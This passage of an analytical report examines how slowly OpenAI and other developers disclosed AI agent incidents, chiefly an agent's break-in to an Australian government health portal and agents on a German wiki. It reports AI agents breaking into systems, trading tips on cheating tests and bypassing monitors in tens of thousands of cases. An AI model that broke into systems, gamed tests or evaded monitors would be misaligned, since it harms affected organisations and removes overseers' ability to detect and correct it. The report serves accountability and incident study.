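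| From then until OpenAI's email at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email until staff saw it at 2:12 p.m. on 11 September | 35.5 hours | The agency, though OpenAI chose the address |
| From then until the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, on 15 September | 4 days | The agency |
| From then until the Prime Minister's office heard, on 19 September | 4 days | The agency and its minister's office |

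The warning took 92 days to get from the event to the Prime Minister's office, 83 of them at OpenAI and nine on the Australian side. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives OpenAI one more day because it counts from 18 June, the American date of the break-in, to the Australian date of the email. If the count starts when OpenAI had documented the incident, the total is 38 days, about three-quarters of them at OpenAI.

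For up to the first 54 days, neither side could have sent a warning because neither knew about the break-in. OpenAI found it during a review of past activity that began after the Hugging Face incident. The agency, Services Australia, had not detected it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent its email.

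OpenAI sent its email to an address the public can use to report security flaws. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Such an address is a reasonable place to report an ordinary software flaw, but OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had broken into a government system, and it had a team in Australia that could have telephoned someone. Albanese objected to how OpenAI sent the warning as well as to the delay.

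The warning about the flaw moved fairly quickly once staff had read the email. Security staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and managers took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day, less than six days after the email arrived. The managers had the authority to close the security hole, so they were the decision-makers for that purpose.

Ministers needed to know that an AI agent had broken into a government system. The agency had rated the incident "low" in impact, which fairly described the data involved but not how unusual the intruder was. The agency's head of cybersecurity chose to brief the minister's office at a regular meeting on 17 September. The minister then asked for an urgent meeting, and two days later her staff told the offices of the Prime Minister and several other ministers.

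Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose field includes the behaviour of AI models, also learned of the incident on 19 September, after an aide to the minister asked whether anyone had involved it. The head of cybersecurity replied that the agency had focused on verifying and fixing the flaw and checking for other damage. The aide suggested contacting the institute on Monday because "we will get asked when they were advised". The institute seems not to have been on the agency's usual contact list for cyber incidents.

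### Waiting for the facts

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts". He said the company had since learned that it was better to warn people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had earlier attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

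Checking a warning before sending it can spare the recipient work on false reports. Services Australia took about four days to confirm the flaw after reading the email. If only one early notice in five were correct, an agency working at that pace would spend 16 days on false reports for every real one, and might begin to ignore early notices.

In this case, though, four weeks of checking did not give the government a clear understanding of the incident. Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email 12 days earlier. A short notice in mid-August, marked as unconfirmed, could have started that conversation a month sooner and let the agency close the portal while both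 sides investigated, which would have left the flaw open to other intruders for less time.

OpenAI has promised to notify affected organisations immediately and update them regularly, as Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon also said the company should use several channels so that its warnings reach more than one part of a government. Sending a warning to several offices makes it less likely to go unread, but each office may assume another is dealing with it, as may have happened with Joseph Kelly's memo at Babcock & Wilcox. Naming the office expected to act in the notice would reduce that risk.

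Telling the affected organisation is separate from telling the public. On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six example cases. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams investigate it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it set no fixed timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

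Cases that affect outsiders generally belong in the complex group. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have been in this group. The six published cases did not include the Medicare break-in, although OpenAI had known about it for over a month. An early announcement could have drawn attackers to the portal, but this was a weaker reason for silence after the agency took the portal offline on 15 September. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of complex cases as soon as possible, but it gives the public a firm date only for the cases likely to matter least.

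On 18 September the Australian agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the break-in without the other's consent. Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September, Australian time, two weeks after the email.

### The German wiki

In another case, OpenAI staff alleged that the company had discouraged them from speaking. From late May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German website that anyone could edit, and exchanged tips there on cheating in tests. Outside researchers found the edits in August and published their findings on 4 September, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day.

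Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the agents' misuse of a German wiki for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in (The Business Times, *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki*, 2026). Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them not to talk about it (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026). Reuters also reported that staff who wanted to investigate met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. That denial does not cover everything the employees alleged, and outsiders cannot easily check anonymous accounts.

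OpenAI said it did not disclose the case because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. As with General Motors' "customer convenience" label, the way a problem was classified determined who heard about it. The distinction had some basis, since the agents had not broken into the wiki the way they broke into Hugging Face. But a reader trying to judge whether OpenAI could contain its agents would have wanted to know about both cases.

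Some authorities may have heard about the wiki before the public did. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it had arrived. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. If OpenAI reported to the Commission before September, European officials knew something that members of Congress had asked about and not been told.

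The researchers could find the messages without OpenAI's cooperation because the agents had written them on a public website. If the agents had used only OpenAI's internal systems, as they did in May and June, nobody outside the company could have found the messages.

### Other developers and the backlog

Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported misalignment incidents months after they happened, as OpenAI did, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

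The time between an incident and its disclosure can be misleading, because a company cannot report what it has not yet noticed. In the Medicare case, almost two-thirds of OpenAI's 83 days may have passed before it knew. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that his company would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". The gap between April and July is consistent with that, since those days would be counted from the date of discovery. A fair comparison of the companies would require the discovery date for each incident, and the dates when the affected organisation and the public heard.

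Many possible incidents remain unexamined. In late September, Mother Jones relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. Axios's sources said most were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records with the help of its own models.

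With a backlog this large, the order in which investigators take the cases can delay a warning more than any rule about who may see it. If 100 investigators each worked eight hours a day on 20,000 cases that took four hours each, they would need 100 working days, or about five months. If they took the cases in random order, a serious one would wait 50 working days on average. Sorting by apparent severity would shorten the wait for most serious cases, but one mistaken for minor could wait until the end.

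### Did limits on access play a part?

The published record mostly supports ordinary explanations for the delays. Staff at OpenAI saw early signs and did not escalate them effectively, the company waited to be sure of its facts, and an Australian agency treated a novel event as a minor one. No document or testimony shows that anyone was refused a warning they asked to see, or that a secrecy rule stopped anyone who wanted to send one.

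Asking whether a phone call would have solved the problem leads to the same conclusion. As far as anyone has disclosed, the team that noticed the agents in May could have called the people who ran the response in July. OpenAI could have called Canberra on any day after 12 August. The wiki case is different, because employees said managers told them to keep quiet about something they already knew. If true, that was suppression, but it did not depend on limiting who could see the information.

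Secrecy may have played an unreported role. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and the company had used information tenting before. If the July responders were outside the model's project, they may not have known what its users had seen. OpenAI's account doesn't address this, and in August the company was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

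In the Australian papers, a briefing note for the minister called the incident "classified", but the released timeline does not make clear in what sense. Officials still discussed the incident across several agencies and ministers' offices within days, and nothing in the timeline suggests that a lack of clearance delayed anyone.

OpenAI's silence about access limits is only weak evidence that they played no part. Suppose an outsider initially sees a 30 percent chance that such limits contributed, and a 50 percent chance that OpenAI would have mentioned them if they had. The silence should lower the first estimate to about 18 percent. If the chance of OpenAI mentioning them was only 10 percent, the estimate falls only to about 28 percent. These figures are assumptions, but a company has obvious reasons to leave out a rule that made its own safety staff less effective. Outside lawyers also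 took part in the investigation, so legal privilege may protect some of what employees told them.

Most of the record comes from the companies. The security firm CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's main findings on Hugging Face, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research independently examined the agents' behaviour. Their work did not make public the messages that staff sent each other in May and June. The imbalance is even clearer for Medicare, because the released emails cover the Australian side almost hour by hour, while OpenAI has explained its own 29 days in a few sentences.

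A few internal records could settle the question, including the list of people admitted to the research model's project, messages from the May team and the June on-call staff, and any access requests that OpenAI refused before 11 July.
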